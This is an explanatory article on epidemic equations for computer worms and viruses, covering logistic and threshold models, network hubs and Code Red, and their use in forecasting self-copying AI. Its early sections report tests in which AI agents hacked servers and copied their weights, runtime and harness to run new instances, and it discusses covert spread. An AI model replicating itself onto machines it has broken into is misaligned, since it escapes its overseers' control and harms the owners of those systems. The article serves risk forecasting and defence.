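# Epidemic models of computer worms and their use in forecasting self-copying AI

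## The basic equations of an epidemic, and what has to be copied

Epidemic models of computer worms use equations from the study of infectious disease to describe how malicious programs spread between machines. Computer scientists have worked with them since the late 1980s. The models divide machines into classes, such as susceptible, infected and removed, and give the rate at which machines pass from one class to the next. Epidemiologists call this a compartmental model, and the usual versions go back to a theory that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published from 1927 onwards.

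In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), AI systems broke into other computers and set up working copies of themselves there, as worms do. The equations that describe worms might help forecast whether self-copying AI would spread, and how fast. That depends on how well the equations worked for worms, which can be checked against a long record, and on how much an AI copy behaves like a worm, for which the evidence is thin and recent. Some of the vocabulary of these models is already used for AI. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gives reproduction numbers for infections that pass between AI agents through shared files, although these infections do not copy the model itself.

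### Worms, viruses and AI replicators

A worm is a program that spreads across a network by itself, usually through a security flaw in some widely used service. A virus needs a carrier, such as a disk, a file or a message, and people to pass it on. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) draws a similar distinction and adds that viruses tend to spread more slowly because they rely on users to act. The paper acknowledges that the line is not sharp. A program that hides in ordinary traffic between machines and needs nobody to open it has features of both, but the paper classes it as a worm. A host is any machine that a given worm or virus can infect.

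In AI, the central object is the file of weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and make up the trained model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* explains that openness comes in degrees, since a developer may release the code that runs a model but keep the weights private, or release the weights with little documentation or under a restrictive licence. An AI replicator is an AI system that sets up further working copies of itself, without human help, on computers it has hacked or paid for.

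A model's weights need other software to do anything. In tests by Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research, a complete copy had three software parts: the weights, an inference runtime (the program that loads the weights and computes the model's output) and an agent harness (the program that turns the output into commands on a computer and feeds the results back to the model). The definition of self-replication in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists nearly the same parts: weights, application code and runtime environment. The software also needs a machine with enough disk space to store it and enough memory on its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for large models.

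A worm has to copy only one small program. Slammer, which spread in 2003, was 376 bytes long. With its headers, it fitted into a single network packet of 404 bytes, according to CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego. The largest model that Air and colleagues had copy itself has about 119 gigabytes of weights, some 300 million times as much, and ran on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A smaller model in the same tests needed only one such GPU. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 119 gigabytes take about 16 minutes to send, and Slammer's packet takes about three millionths of a second. Air and colleagues put a full replication, including installation, at 30 to 60 minutes. They also point out that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, so there are far fewer possible hosts than computers.

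A language model normally has no access to its own weights, as Hintze (2026) observes in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, but an agent with console access to the file system can copy the weights file and start a new instance without reading the file's contents. If the model is open-weight, the file need not come from the parent. In a minority of the Palisade runs, the agent had the new machine download the weights from a public repository. Either way the copy is exact, so a lineage of this kind does not mutate as a biological pathogen does. A model could instead train a successor on its own output. Hintze tried this with one of the smallest pre-trained models and estimates that each copy takes billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and days of GPU time. He also expects that the size of current models would make their covert spread easy to detect, though better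 hardware and algorithms may change this.

The number of infected hosts is a reasonable measure of a worm's spread, since an infected host normally starts looking for others straight away. But an AI can't spread from a hacked server that holds its weights and lacks the memory to run them. From here on, a copy therefore means one running AI system that can help make more. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts the same way, leaving out machines and stored files.

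### The logistic curve

Take a pool of N hosts and let i be the fraction of them that the worm has infected. While almost every host is still susceptible, each infected host infects β others per unit of time. This β is the infection rate. Later on, some attempts land on hosts that already have the worm, and only the share 1 − i of them leads to anything. Over a short time dt the number of infected hosts thus rises by

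N di = (N i) × β(1 − i) × dt,

that is, by the number of infected hosts, times what each of them achieves per unit of time, times the time that passes. Dividing by N and dt gives

di/dt = βi(1 − i).

This is the SI model, after its two classes, susceptible and infected. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived it by these steps for the Code Red worm of 2001, writing K where β stands here. The solution is the logistic curve,

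i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T))),

where T is the moment at which half the hosts are infected. Well before T the exponential term in the denominator is negligible beside the 1, and i grows exponentially at rate β. Well after T the fraction levels off towards 1. On a graph this makes a stretched S. The size of the pool has dropped out of the equation, so a thousand hosts and a million hosts follow the same curve if β and the starting fraction are the same. (For a worm that tries addresses at random β is itself higher where vulnerable hosts are more common, so N can come back in through that door.)

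### Removal and the threshold

In the SI model, an infected host stays infected permanently. In practice, administrators clean infected machines, switch them off or disconnect them from the network. The removal rate, δ, is the chance per unit of time that one of these things happens to an infected host, so an infection lasts 1/δ on average. The form of the model depends on what happens to the host afterwards.

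If a cleaned host can catch the worm again, for instance because somebody restored it without closing the security hole, it goes back among the susceptible. This is the SIS model:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi.

If the cleaned host is patched or gone, it leaves the game. The SIR model, with R for removed, needs two equations, one for the susceptible fraction s and one for i:

ds/dt = −βsi, and di/dt = βsi − δi.

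At the start of an outbreak, i is tiny and nearly every host is susceptible, so both equations reduce to di/dt = (β − δ)i. The number of infected hosts then grows exponentially at the rate r = β − δ and doubles every ln 2 / r, or about 0.693/r. An infected host causes β new infections per unit of time and stays infected for 1/δ on average, so the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections it causes while nothing yet limits growth, is β/δ.

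The infection grows if β is greater than δ, which is equivalent to R0 being above 1 and to r being positive. Below this boundary, called the epidemic threshold, the infection dies out. The equations describe averages, so an R0 above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak. Somebody may clean the first few infected hosts before they infect any others.

Suppose there are 100,000 hosts, 10 of them infected on day 0, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.2 per day. Then R0 is 3, r is 0.4 per day and the doubling time is about 1.7 days. The table gives the number of infected hosts, first without removal and then with removal and reinfection.

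| Day | SI (δ = 0) | SIS (δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 200 | 74 |
| 10 | 3,900 | 540 |
| 15 | 45,000 | 3,800 |
| 20 | 94,000 | 21,000 |
| 30 | nearly 100,000 | 64,000 |

Removal slows the worm's spread and lowers the maximum number of hosts infected at once. The SIS curve levels off where new infections and removals balance, at the fraction 1 − 1/R0, here two thirds of the hosts, and stays there indefinitely. In the SIR version of the same run, infections peak and then die out. The number infected begins to fall once the susceptible fraction has dropped to 1/R0, or one third, when about 30% of hosts are infected. By the end, about 94% of hosts have been infected. If δ rises to 0.7 and β stays the same, R0 falls to 0.86, the number of infected hosts halves about every seven days, and the expected number infected falls from 10 to about 0.5 after a month.

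### Why growth rate and reproduction number differ

R0 counts new infections per generation, not per unit of time, so it doesn't measure how fast an epidemic grows. Multiplying both β and δ in the run above by ten leaves R0 at 3 but makes everything happen ten times as fast, so the doubling time falls from 1.7 days to about four hours. Converting between R0 and the growth rate requires the generation time, which is the average time between a host or copy starting up and its producing the next.

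The growth rate and the mean generation time are not enough to determine R0 either, because R0 also depends on how generation times vary around the mean. Suppose a population of AI copies doubles every 3 days, which is a growth rate of r = 0.231 a day, and the mean generation time T is 5 days. (T here is no longer the midpoint of the logistic curve.) If every generation takes exactly 5 days, the population multiplies by R0 in each 5-day step, so R0 = e^(rT), or about 3.2. If instead the copies are subject to constant rates, as in the SIR model, their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, with many short values and a few long ones. Then R0 = β/δ = 1 + r/δ, and with a mean of 1/δ = 5 days, R0 is about 2.2.

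Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed that both formulas are special cases of one equation:

1/R = ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da.

Here a is the time since the parent's infection, g(a) is the distribution of generation times, and the integral runs over all a from zero upwards. R is the reproduction number, which equals R0 when nothing yet limits growth. The factor e^(−ra) gives more weight to early offspring because they have longer to produce offspring of their own. If half of the new infections come a little early and half a little late, the early ones gain more weight than the late ones lose. Variation in generation time therefore speeds up an epidemic with a given R, so a given growth rate implies a smaller R than it would without variation. If only r and T are known, the R of a growing epidemic could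 be anywhere above 1, up to and including e^(rT).

How much this matters depends on the case. For the 1918 influenza pandemic, Wallinga and Lipsitch took a growth rate of 0.20 a day and a mean generation time of 2.85 days, and obtained a reproduction number of 1.57 with the SIR formula and 1.77 with the upper bound. Using the observed spread of generation times, they obtained 1.73. For hepatitis C, with growth of 0.096 a year and generations of around 20 years, the two formulas give 2.9 and 6.8. By their rule of thumb, if generation times follow a normal distribution, the upper bound overshoots by less than 5% when the standard deviation is below 46% of the doubling time. In the example of the AI copies, that limit on the standard deviation would be about 1.4 days.

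The gap matters because defenders must prevent a share 1 − 1/R0 of new infections to stop growth. In the AI example, that share is about 69% on the first reading and 54% on the second. Even an accurate count of copies over time is not enough to determine which reading is right.

### What the equations assume

Staniford and colleagues were open about the simplifications in their version of the SI model. One of them, that an infected host stays infected, goes away when δ enters the equations. Four others remain in the SIS and SIR models as written above:

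- Random mixing: an infected host is equally likely to reach any other host. Without this the product of infected and susceptible fractions would not give the rate of new infections.
- A fixed pool of hosts. N does not change during the outbreak, so nobody connects new vulnerable machines, and hosts leave the susceptible class only by becoming infected. Staniford and colleagues ignored patching during the spread, and also the machines that people switch off at night.
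- Constant rates. β and δ are the same for every host, whatever its processor, connection or location, and the same on the first day as on the last.
- Independent infections: each infected host makes its attempts alone, so twice as many infected hosts produce twice as many new infections while susceptible ones are plentiful. Crawley and Tanaka drop this assumption for AI agents that work together.

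## 1987 to 2003: PC viruses, thresholds and contact networks

Random mixing was the first of these assumptions to fail. Early PC viruses spread on floppy disks, and people gave disks to colleagues and friends far more often than to strangers. *Fighting Computer Viruses* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1997) reports that Brain, the first virus whose spread outside the laboratory is well documented, turned up on several dozen disks at the University of Delaware in October 1987. Over the next few years, some forecasters assumed that only the number of computers could slow such viruses down.

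### Forecasts of exponential growth

In 1988 W. H. Murray proposed in the journal *Computers & Security* that people fighting computer viruses should borrow from epidemiology, but he offered no equations. The same journal published Gleissner's *A mathematical theory for the spread of computer viruses* in 1989.

Peter Tippett, who ran a software company in Cleveland, predicted that every computer virus would multiply exponentially until it had reached about a fifth of all computers, and more slowly after that. His paper *The Kinetics of Computer Virus Replication* appeared in the proceedings of a New York conference in March 1991. Tech Monitor reported his estimate that viruses would directly or indirectly affect up to 8 million personal computers within two years, and might cost more than $5 billion to $10 billion over five years.

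Surveys of companies seemed to support him. One by the firm Certus put the doubling time of the virus problem at 1.8 months between June 1989 and June 1990, which would mean a hundredfold increase every year. Later estimates were 4.3 months (Certus) and 5.2 months (the market researcher Dataquest). Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, who studied viruses at IBM, had better data and used them to test the method in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992). For the first three quarters of 1990, an exponential curve with a doubling time of 4.7 months was an excellent fit to their records. On that curve, incidents per quarter should have risen by a factor of 9.0 between the third quarter of 1990 and the last quarter of 1991, but they rose by a factor of only 2.5. The 1991 data alone gave a doubling time of 12 months, and a straight line would have fitted the whole period considerably better.

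Part of the trouble was that Tippett's theory described copies of one virus, but Dataquest fitted it to incidents from all viruses together, which also increase whenever somebody writes a new virus. Dataquest's statistic was the share of organisations with at least one incident, which depends heavily on the organisations' size. The *New York Times* then reported it as a share of PC users. Kephart and White reckoned that such reports made the problem look about a thousand times worse than it was. In *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses*, Alan Solomon, a British developer of anti-virus software, complained that people were drawing exponential curves through two points, one of which was an arbitrary date when a single copy of a single virus was supposed to exist.

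### A virus on a graph

Kephart and White had by then published their own model in *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses* (1991). Each PC is a node, and an arrow runs from one PC to another if software passes from the first to the second. A firm that hands out disks and takes none back therefore has only outgoing arrows. An infected PC infects each PC its arrows point to at rate b, and infections are removed at rate δ. This is the SIS model with a graph in place of random mixing.

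In the simplest version, the arrows are random, with an average of ⟨k⟩ leaving each PC. While nearly all other PCs are clean, an infected PC causes b⟨k⟩ new infections per unit of time. That product is the β of the earlier equations, so when PCs have many arrows, a virus can spread only if b⟨k⟩ is greater than δ.

A virus above the threshold can still die out by bad luck. Let q be the chance that this happens to the line of infections that starts from one PC, while nearly every other PC is clean. The next event is either a cure, with probability δ/(β + δ), or a new infection, with probability β/(β + δ). After a new infection there are two infected PCs, and both lines have to end, which has probability q². So

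q = δ/(β + δ) + q² × β/(β + δ).

The solutions are 1 and δ/β. Above the threshold the smaller one applies, and the chance of extinction is δ/β, or 1/R0. With an R0 of 3, a virus that starts on one PC dies out in one case out of three. If it starts on ten PCs, all ten lines have to fail, and the chance falls to one in 59,000. A simulation of 100 PCs in *Computer Viruses* by White, Kephart and Chess (1995) has infections happening five times as fast as cures. The equations then give a plateau at 80 PCs, and a one in five chance that a virus starting on a single PC never gets that far. In a second run, with an infection rate 10% below the cure rate, the virus reached a few PCs and vanished. (In any finite population chance would eventually finish off the thriving virus too, but the expected wait grows roughly exponentially with the number of machines.)

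If each PC shares disks with only a few others, the equations overestimate the spread. Suppose they give an R0 of 3, but every PC shares disks with only two others. Many infectious contacts then reach a PC that already has the virus. The chance that an infected PC infects a given neighbour before its owner cleans it is b/(b + δ), or 0.6 in this case. It therefore infects an average of 1.2 different PCs, not 3. With twenty neighbours and the same calculated R0, it infects 2.6. Sparse contact therefore makes an epidemic less likely and lowers its plateau.

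Local contact also changes how infections grow. Kephart and colleagues describe software sharing as cliquish: if Alice shares with Bob and Bob with Carol, then Alice and Carol probably share too. Inside such a group the virus soon runs out of clean machines, and new infections happen mostly at the edge of the infected region. On a flat grid where every PC shares only with its nearest neighbours, the edge grows as the square root of the infected area, so the number of infected PCs grows as the square of time. Along a chain it grows linearly. White and colleagues likewise report that localised sharing can slow the global spread until it is roughly linear. Linear growth has no fixed doubling time. A count that has grown linearly from zero for four months takes another four months to double, and after a year it takes another year. The doubling times in the surveys lengthened in much the same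 way, although the surveys combined many viruses.

### What IBM counted

The evidence for slow growth came from several hundred thousand PCs in companies that used anti-virus software and reported every infection to a central office. The sample was international but weighted towards the United States. For each incident, IBM recorded the date, the place, the virus, and the number of PCs and diskettes infected. An incident began when a virus entered an organisation from outside and ended when all the machines it had reached were clean. A reinfection from a disk missed in the clean-up counted as part of the same incident. If software caught the virus on a diskette from outside before it infected anything, the incident had size zero.

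Counting incidents separately from infected PCs let Kephart and White use a well-protected sample of companies to estimate how common a virus was among less protected computers elsewhere. If viruses hardly spread inside the sample, nearly every incident is a new arrival from outside, and the rate of arrivals is proportional to how common the virus is there. This works only if outside viruses remain equally likely to get into the companies over time, which Kephart and White had to assume.

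Viruses spread very little inside the sample. While the companies were introducing their defences, the average incident involved 3.4 PCs. In 1991 it involved 1.6, and 80% of incidents stopped at one PC or none. These averages give a rough estimate of the reproduction number inside the companies. If an incident starts with one infected PC and each infected PC infects R others on average, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R). An average of 3.4 corresponds to an R of about 0.7, and 1.6 to about 0.4. The true values would be a little higher because the averages include incidents of size zero. In the earlier period, incidents of more than five PCs were only 12% of the total but accounted for 59% of the infected PCs, so counting incidents alone would have missed most of the damage.

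Few viruses spread widely in the real world. By early 1992 IBM had more than 700 in its collection and had seen 15% to 20% of them in real incidents. The share was below 10% in 1995 and about 5% in 1997, as the collection grew past 10,000. In 1991 the ten most common viruses caused 69% of incidents, and two of them, Stoned and Jerusalem, caused 34%. Those two accounted for 55% of incidents in North America and 18% elsewhere, and Kephart and White said they had no convincing explanation for the difference.

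*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), also by Kephart and White, used the graph model to interpret these data. Many viruses were rare partly because they were below the epidemic threshold, and localised exchange of software could account for growth slower than exponential. To explain why so few machines in well-protected companies had viruses, the study proposed a "kill signal", in which finding a virus on one machine prompts the people who exchange software with it to check their own. Viruses are then removed fastest where infections are most likely, which is more effective than checking the same number of machines at random. Kephart and White had suggested the idea in 1991, in a passage quoted in Stanford University's *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses*, and suspected that it might be one of the most powerful ways to stop an epidemic. But the 1993 study offers it only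 as a possible explanation, and the data do not isolate its effect because the companies had also trained their users and installed anti-virus software.

Another weakness of counting detected viruses is that the count rises when more people look for them. News reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of disks on 6 March 1992. Many people bought anti-virus software, and reports of incidents reached a record in the two weeks before that date, although viruses were no more common than before. People found the Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo. IBM estimated that ordinary hardware faults would cause about as many disk failures that day as the virus would.

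The models did not adequately explain why a successful virus typically spread roughly linearly for about a year and then levelled off on only a small fraction of PCs. The SIS plateau is 1 − 1/R0, so a virus that settles on one PC in a thousand needs an R0 of about 1.001, whereas an R0 of 1.1 already gives 9%. Many different viruses were unlikely to all be so close to the threshold, and Kephart and colleagues concluded that the simple model was inadequate. In their simulations, sparse sharing lowered the plateau, but not by enough to match the data.

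Solomon suggested instead that people take precautions only after they have had a virus, so he let the chance of detection rise with the share of infected PCs. In one of his settings, the infection rate is 0.1 and the detection rate is 0.01, giving a plateau of 90%. If experience raises detection to 0.5, the plateau in his formula drops to about 15%. The threshold doesn't change, because nobody has any experience when the first infection arrives. The lower plateau is closer to what IBM saw, but still far too high.

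### When the machines changed

The models so far keep β and δ constant. That may be a safe assumption over a few months, but over a few years PCs changed, and classes of virus came and went as a result. White and colleagues followed several viruses through these changes.

Brain infected only diskettes, and only when a PC started up from one. Once hard disks became standard, PCs rarely started from diskettes, and Brain's infection rate collapsed. Stoned could infect hard disks, but it spread only to diskettes in the first drive, and it was originally a virus of 5.25-inch diskettes. When manufacturers moved to 3.5-inch drives, Stoned gradually had fewer machines it could spread between. Form had neither of these limits. It became the most common virus in the world during 1993 and reached a rough equilibrium by the end of 1994.

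The largest shift was from file viruses, which attach themselves to programs, to boot viruses, which live in the part of a disk that a computer reads at start-up. The two types caused about equally many incidents around 1991, but boot viruses caused nearly 90% by the second quarter of 1995. Jerusalem, a file virus and one of the most common viruses in 1990, caused five incidents in the sample in 1994. IBM's laboratory tests suggested that Windows 3.0 and 3.1 were the cause. Windows often failed to start with a typical file virus in memory, so users had to remove the virus to keep working, perhaps without knowing it was there. Most boot viruses let Windows run normally and kept infecting diskettes while it ran. In the model's terms, Windows sharply raised δ for file viruses and barely changed either rate for boot viruses. Better anti-virus software cannot explain the shift, since even old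 versions detected all the common viruses of both types.

The IBM group used this to predict in 1994 that boot viruses would keep rising and file viruses would keep falling, and that some boot viruses that were still rare, but could spread from within Windows, would catch up with the common ones. All of this had happened a year later. In 1995 the group also expected Windows 95 to make every DOS virus then in circulation less common, and two years later Kephart and colleagues reported a precipitous decline in boot viruses. These forecasts were based on what each virus needed from a machine, and they did much better than the exponential curves. But they predicted only the direction of change, not its size, and only for existing viruses. Within months of the 1995 paper, the first macro virus in circulation, Concept, was spreading in Microsoft Word documents. People exchange documents far more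 freely than programs, which gives such viruses a higher infection rate, and by 1997 Concept was the most common virus in the world.

Email then made exchange even faster. A yearly industry survey, which Stanford University reproduces, found 32 infections a month per 1,000 PCs in early 1998 and 80 in early 1999. The Stanford page attributes the jump to viruses such as Happy99 and Melissa, which mailed themselves to the user's contacts.

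### Hubs

In *Physical Review Letters* in April 2001, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani offered another explanation for why infections levelled off at low levels. They argued that earlier models had given every computer about the same number of contacts, whereas on the internet a desktop PC may have one link and a large server a great many. In their SIS model, the number of links, k, varies from host to host.

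Let P(k) be the share of hosts that have k links and i_k the infected fraction among them, and let infection cross each link at rate b in either direction. A host with k links has k chances of catching the virus, so

di_k/dt = bk(1 − i_k)Θ − δi_k,

where Θ is the chance that the host at the other end of a randomly chosen link is infected. A host with many links is at the end of many of them, so its infection counts in proportion to k:

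Θ = Σ kP(k)i_k / ⟨k⟩.

At the start of an outbreak 1 − i_k is practically 1. Multiplying the equation for di_k/dt by kP(k)/⟨k⟩ and adding up over all k then gives

dΘ/dt = (b⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − δ)Θ,

where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared number of links. The virus spreads if b/δ is greater than ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. The square is there because a host with many links counts twice over: it is more likely to catch the virus, and once it has the virus it passes it to more hosts.

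In one network, every host has four links. In another, 98 of every 100 hosts have two links and the other two have 102 each, so the average is also four. If the virus crosses each link at a rate of 0.01 per day in both networks and an infection lasts five days on average, then δ is 0.2 per day and b/δ is 0.05.

| | Every host has 4 links | 98% have 2 links, 2% have 102 |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨k⟩ | 4 | 4 |
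| ⟨k²⟩ | 16 | 212 |
| Threshold for b/δ | 0.25 | 0.019 |
| Early growth rate per day | −0.16 | +0.33 |
| Outcome at b/δ = 0.05 | halves every 4.3 days | doubles every 2.1 days |

In both networks, a randomly chosen host would, if infected, pass the virus on 0.2 times on average. Anyone who measured only that average would expect the virus to die out in both.

In many networks, which physicists call scale-free, the share of hosts with k links falls off roughly as k^(−γ). Hosts with k links then contribute an amount proportional to k^(2−γ) to ⟨k²⟩. If γ is above 2 but no greater than 3, the sum of these contributions grows without limit as larger hubs enter the network, while the average number of links, ⟨k⟩, stays finite. The ratio ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ therefore tends to zero, and in an infinite network any virus can persist, however slowly it spreads.

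The result was attractive because it meant a virus can persist at a very low level without an R0 just above 1. For γ = 3 and a minimum of m links per host, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the infected fraction settles at about 2e^(−δ/(mb)) when b/δ is small. With m = 3 and b/δ = 0.05, that is about 0.25%, or two to three machines in a thousand.

APS Physics' *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly* reported that the findings matched trends in data from an organisation that tracked computer viruses. It quoted Mark Newman, a complex-systems expert at the Santa Fe Institute, who thought such models instructive but only a rough approximation of how the internet works. The match is indirect evidence at best, because a virus on a disk or in a document spreads when people share disks and documents, and the network of people who do so need not have the same hubs as the internet's wiring.

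### Immunity and well-defended hubs

Alun Lloyd and Robert May responded in *Science* in May 2001. They agreed that the best-connected machines transmit most infections and that defenders should concentrate on them. Whipple (2001) reports in *Under the Microscope* that Lloyd objected to the physicists' model because it let a cleaned host catch the same virus again and go on spreading it, whereas most people gain some immunity after an infection.

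A host with immunity cannot catch the virus again from a neighbour it has infected, so a host infected along one of its k links can pass the virus on along only the other k − 1. In the network above where every host has four links, the threshold for b/δ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 under an SIR model with random links. In the network with hubs, it rises only from 0.0189 to 0.0196, so immunity doesn't restore the threshold that hubs have removed. But with immunity the virus soon runs out of hubs to infect and dies out, so the prediction that viruses linger for years depends on reinfection. Real PCs were somewhere between having lasting immunity and having none. An owner who installed anti-virus software after an infection had something like immunity to known viruses, but in Solomon's experience people stopped using such precautions after a while.

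Lloyd also pointed out that the most highly connected machines usually belong to people who know how to deal with viruses, which is a stronger objection to the physicists' result. If the removal rate δ_k depends on a host's number of links k, the same derivation puts the threshold where the sum of bk²P(k)/(δ_k⟨k⟩) over all k equals 1. In the network with hubs, the virus dies out if administrators clean the hubs within 1.8 days on average instead of five, even if the other 98% of machines are looked after no better than before. Cleaning those other machines immediately and leaving the hubs alone would not stop the virus, because about half of all links end at a hub and the hubs would go on infecting one another. *Degree dependent transmission rates in epidemic processes* (2021) gives a related result for scale-free networks in general: the threshold can stay above zero even when γ is below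 3, if the transmission rate depends in the right way on how many contacts the two hosts have.

### The largest eigenvalue

The formula ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ uses only the number of links per host and takes it that they are otherwise arranged at random. In 2003 Yang Wang, Deepayan Chakrabarti and colleagues gave a condition that works for any arrangement. Write the network as a matrix A, a square table with one row and one column per host, that has a 1 where two hosts are in contact and a 0 everywhere else. If p_j is the chance that host j has the virus, then early in an outbreak

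dp_j/dt = b Σ A_jk p_k − δp_j,

where the sum runs over all hosts k. Multiplying a list of numbers by A again and again soon stretches it by nearly the same factor each time in an ordinary connected network, and this factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The infection grows in the long run at the rate bλ₁ − δ, so the threshold for b/δ is 1/λ₁.

The earlier results are special cases. If every host has four links, λ₁ is 4. If links are random and there are strong hubs, λ₁ is close to ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. For other arrangements, the two formulas give different thresholds. In a star network, where one server is linked to 100 PCs that have no other contacts, the degree formula gives a threshold of 0.02. The largest eigenvalue is the square root of 100, so the eigenvalue threshold is 0.1. It is five times as high because a PC can pass the virus only back to the server it came from. The eigenvalue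 condition is also an approximation. It treats the infections of neighbouring hosts as independent, which overstates the spread, so the true SIS threshold is usually somewhat above 1/λ₁. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* extends the approach to a wide class of other models, including ones with immunity.

The matrix of a finite network has a finite largest eigenvalue, so the threshold never reaches zero. For the scale-free network with γ = 3 and at least three links per host, the degree formula gives a threshold of roughly 2/(3 ln N), where N is the number of hosts. That is 0.072 for ten thousand hosts, 0.048 for a million and 0.032 for a billion. A virus with b/δ = 0.05 would die out in the smallest of these networks and could persist in the other two. The threshold falls slowly as the network grows, but at a billion hosts it is far below the 0.17 of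 a network in which every host has six links, about the same average. If no host in the scale-free network can have more than 100 contacts, the threshold is about 0.09 however many hosts there are.

Hubs can also make early growth a poor predictor of an outbreak's eventual size, because the outbreak spreads first to the hosts that are easiest to reach and infect. In *Initial growth rates of epidemics fail to predict their reach*, Muchnik, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2020) found in a large malware dataset that most outbreaks that grew rapidly at first died out before reaching a significant fraction of machines. They attributed this to large differences in how susceptible machines are.

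By 2003, researchers had good theoretical grounds to think that contact structure can determine whether an outbreak happens, even when the virus, the speed of cleaning and the average number of contacts are the same. They had much less data on who was in contact with whom. This shortage matters less for worms that try internet addresses at random, since they can reach any vulnerable machine on the open internet from any other.

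## 2001: Code Red and the logistic curve

The Code Red worm tried internet addresses at random, so its spread came close to the random mixing that the basic equations assume. It infected computers running Microsoft's IIS web server through a security flaw that the company eEye made public on 18 June 2001. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July and spread slowly. A second version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July and had infected about 359,000 hosts by midnight. It then stopped because its author had programmed it to spread only from the 1st to the 19th of each month. Code Red stayed in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it, but an unpatched machine could catch it again.

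### Counting hosts from unused addresses

Nobody has a good reason to contact an internet address with no computer behind it, so a network of such addresses is convenient for detecting worms. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy used a research network that held one in every 256 internet addresses, and two smaller networks at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory with 65,536 addresses each. They counted a host as infected once it had sent web connection requests to at least two nonexistent machines on these networks. A worm that tries six random addresses a second hits the large network every 43 seconds on average, but hits a network of 65,536 addresses only once every three hours.

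The total for 19 July was 359,104 hosts. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, had already published this number and called it a lower bound, since the monitors recorded only a sample of the scans. They gave the duration both as about 13 hours and as less than 14. The outbreak began 14 hours before midnight. The count may include some hosts that were scanning the internet for other reasons, but there were normally 100 to 600 of these in any two hours, so they can make up at most about 2% of the total.

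New infections peaked at just over 2,000 a minute, but nobody knows how long that rate lasted. At 16:30 UTC, close to the peak, a filter the university had installed to block the worm's traffic cut off the main monitor. The backup data have a gap from 16:51 to 17:21, and all the hosts infected during the gap appear as a spike of 7,700 in the minute recording resumed.

### Staniford's fit

Staniford posted *Code-Red* (2001), a model of the outbreak, to a security mailing list less than eight hours after the worm stopped. He fitted the logistic curve by hand to hourly scan counts from the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio, with an infection rate of 1.8 per hour. Staniford and colleagues later named this use of the SI model the random constant spread model.

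The table compares his data with the curve from the 2002 paper, which has β = 1.8, its midpoint at 15.9 hours UTC and a ceiling of 510,000 scans an hour. The scan counts leave out a background of about 13,200 an hour, the average for the eight hours before the worm took off. (The paper labels its times as US Central. The table takes them as Ohio time, which puts the midpoint close to the one in CAIDA's data.)

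| Hour starting (UTC) | Scans above background | Logistic curve | Different sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 3,600 | 2,700 | 3,300 |
| 14:00 | 23,400 | 16,200 | 7,800 |
| 15:00 | 103,000 | 84,000 | 26,800 |
| 16:00 | 282,000 | 278,000 | 68,100 |
| 17:00 | 453,000 | 448,000 | 103,500 |
| 18:00 | 508,000 | 499,000 | 113,500 |
| 19:00 | 500,000 | 508,000 | 115,100 |
| 20:00 | 501,000 | 510,000 | 90,900 |

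From 16:00 on, the curve is within 2% of the counts, but in the first three hours it is too low by 18% to 31%. Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the number of scans rather than the number of sources because an infected host can take hours to reach a particular small network, so the number of sources lags behind the number of infected hosts.

In another version of *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown compared the same equation with CAIDA's host counts. They used 360,000 hosts (N), a β of 1.6 per hour and a midpoint at 16:00 UTC. A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, where it adds βN/4 hosts per unit of time. With these values, that is 2,400 hosts a minute, not far above the peak that CAIDA observed.

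### Why the first version stayed small

Staniford also used the model to work out what had happened. According to eEye, which had taken the worm's code apart, Code Red started its random-number generator from a fixed number, called a seed, so every copy tried the same lists of addresses in the same order. This agrees with CAIDA's records, in which each machine infected by the first version tried the same 23 addresses in the large network, all within its first 15 minutes.

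A new copy of such a worm starts at the top of the lists, where earlier copies have already infected every vulnerable host. If all copies work at the same speed, it never catches up with the first one. A thousand infected hosts therefore infect new hosts no faster than one, which breaks the assumption that infections are independent. The total number of new infections per hour is β(1 − i), and growth is linear. At 1.8 an hour, a worm that starts on one host has infected about 44 after a day. With the same β and a different random list for each copy, it reaches half of 360,000 hosts in about seven hours.

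Staniford concluded that the fixed-seed worm could not have caused the jump in scans on 19 July and that somebody must have released a corrected version that morning. Later analysis of the new worm's code confirmed this.

### Calculating the infection rate

Epidemiologists usually have to estimate β from the outbreak itself. For a worm that tries addresses at random, they can calculate it from the number of scans per unit of time, σ, the number of vulnerable hosts, N, and the number of possible addresses, which was 2^32, or about 4.3 billion:

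β = σN / 2^32.

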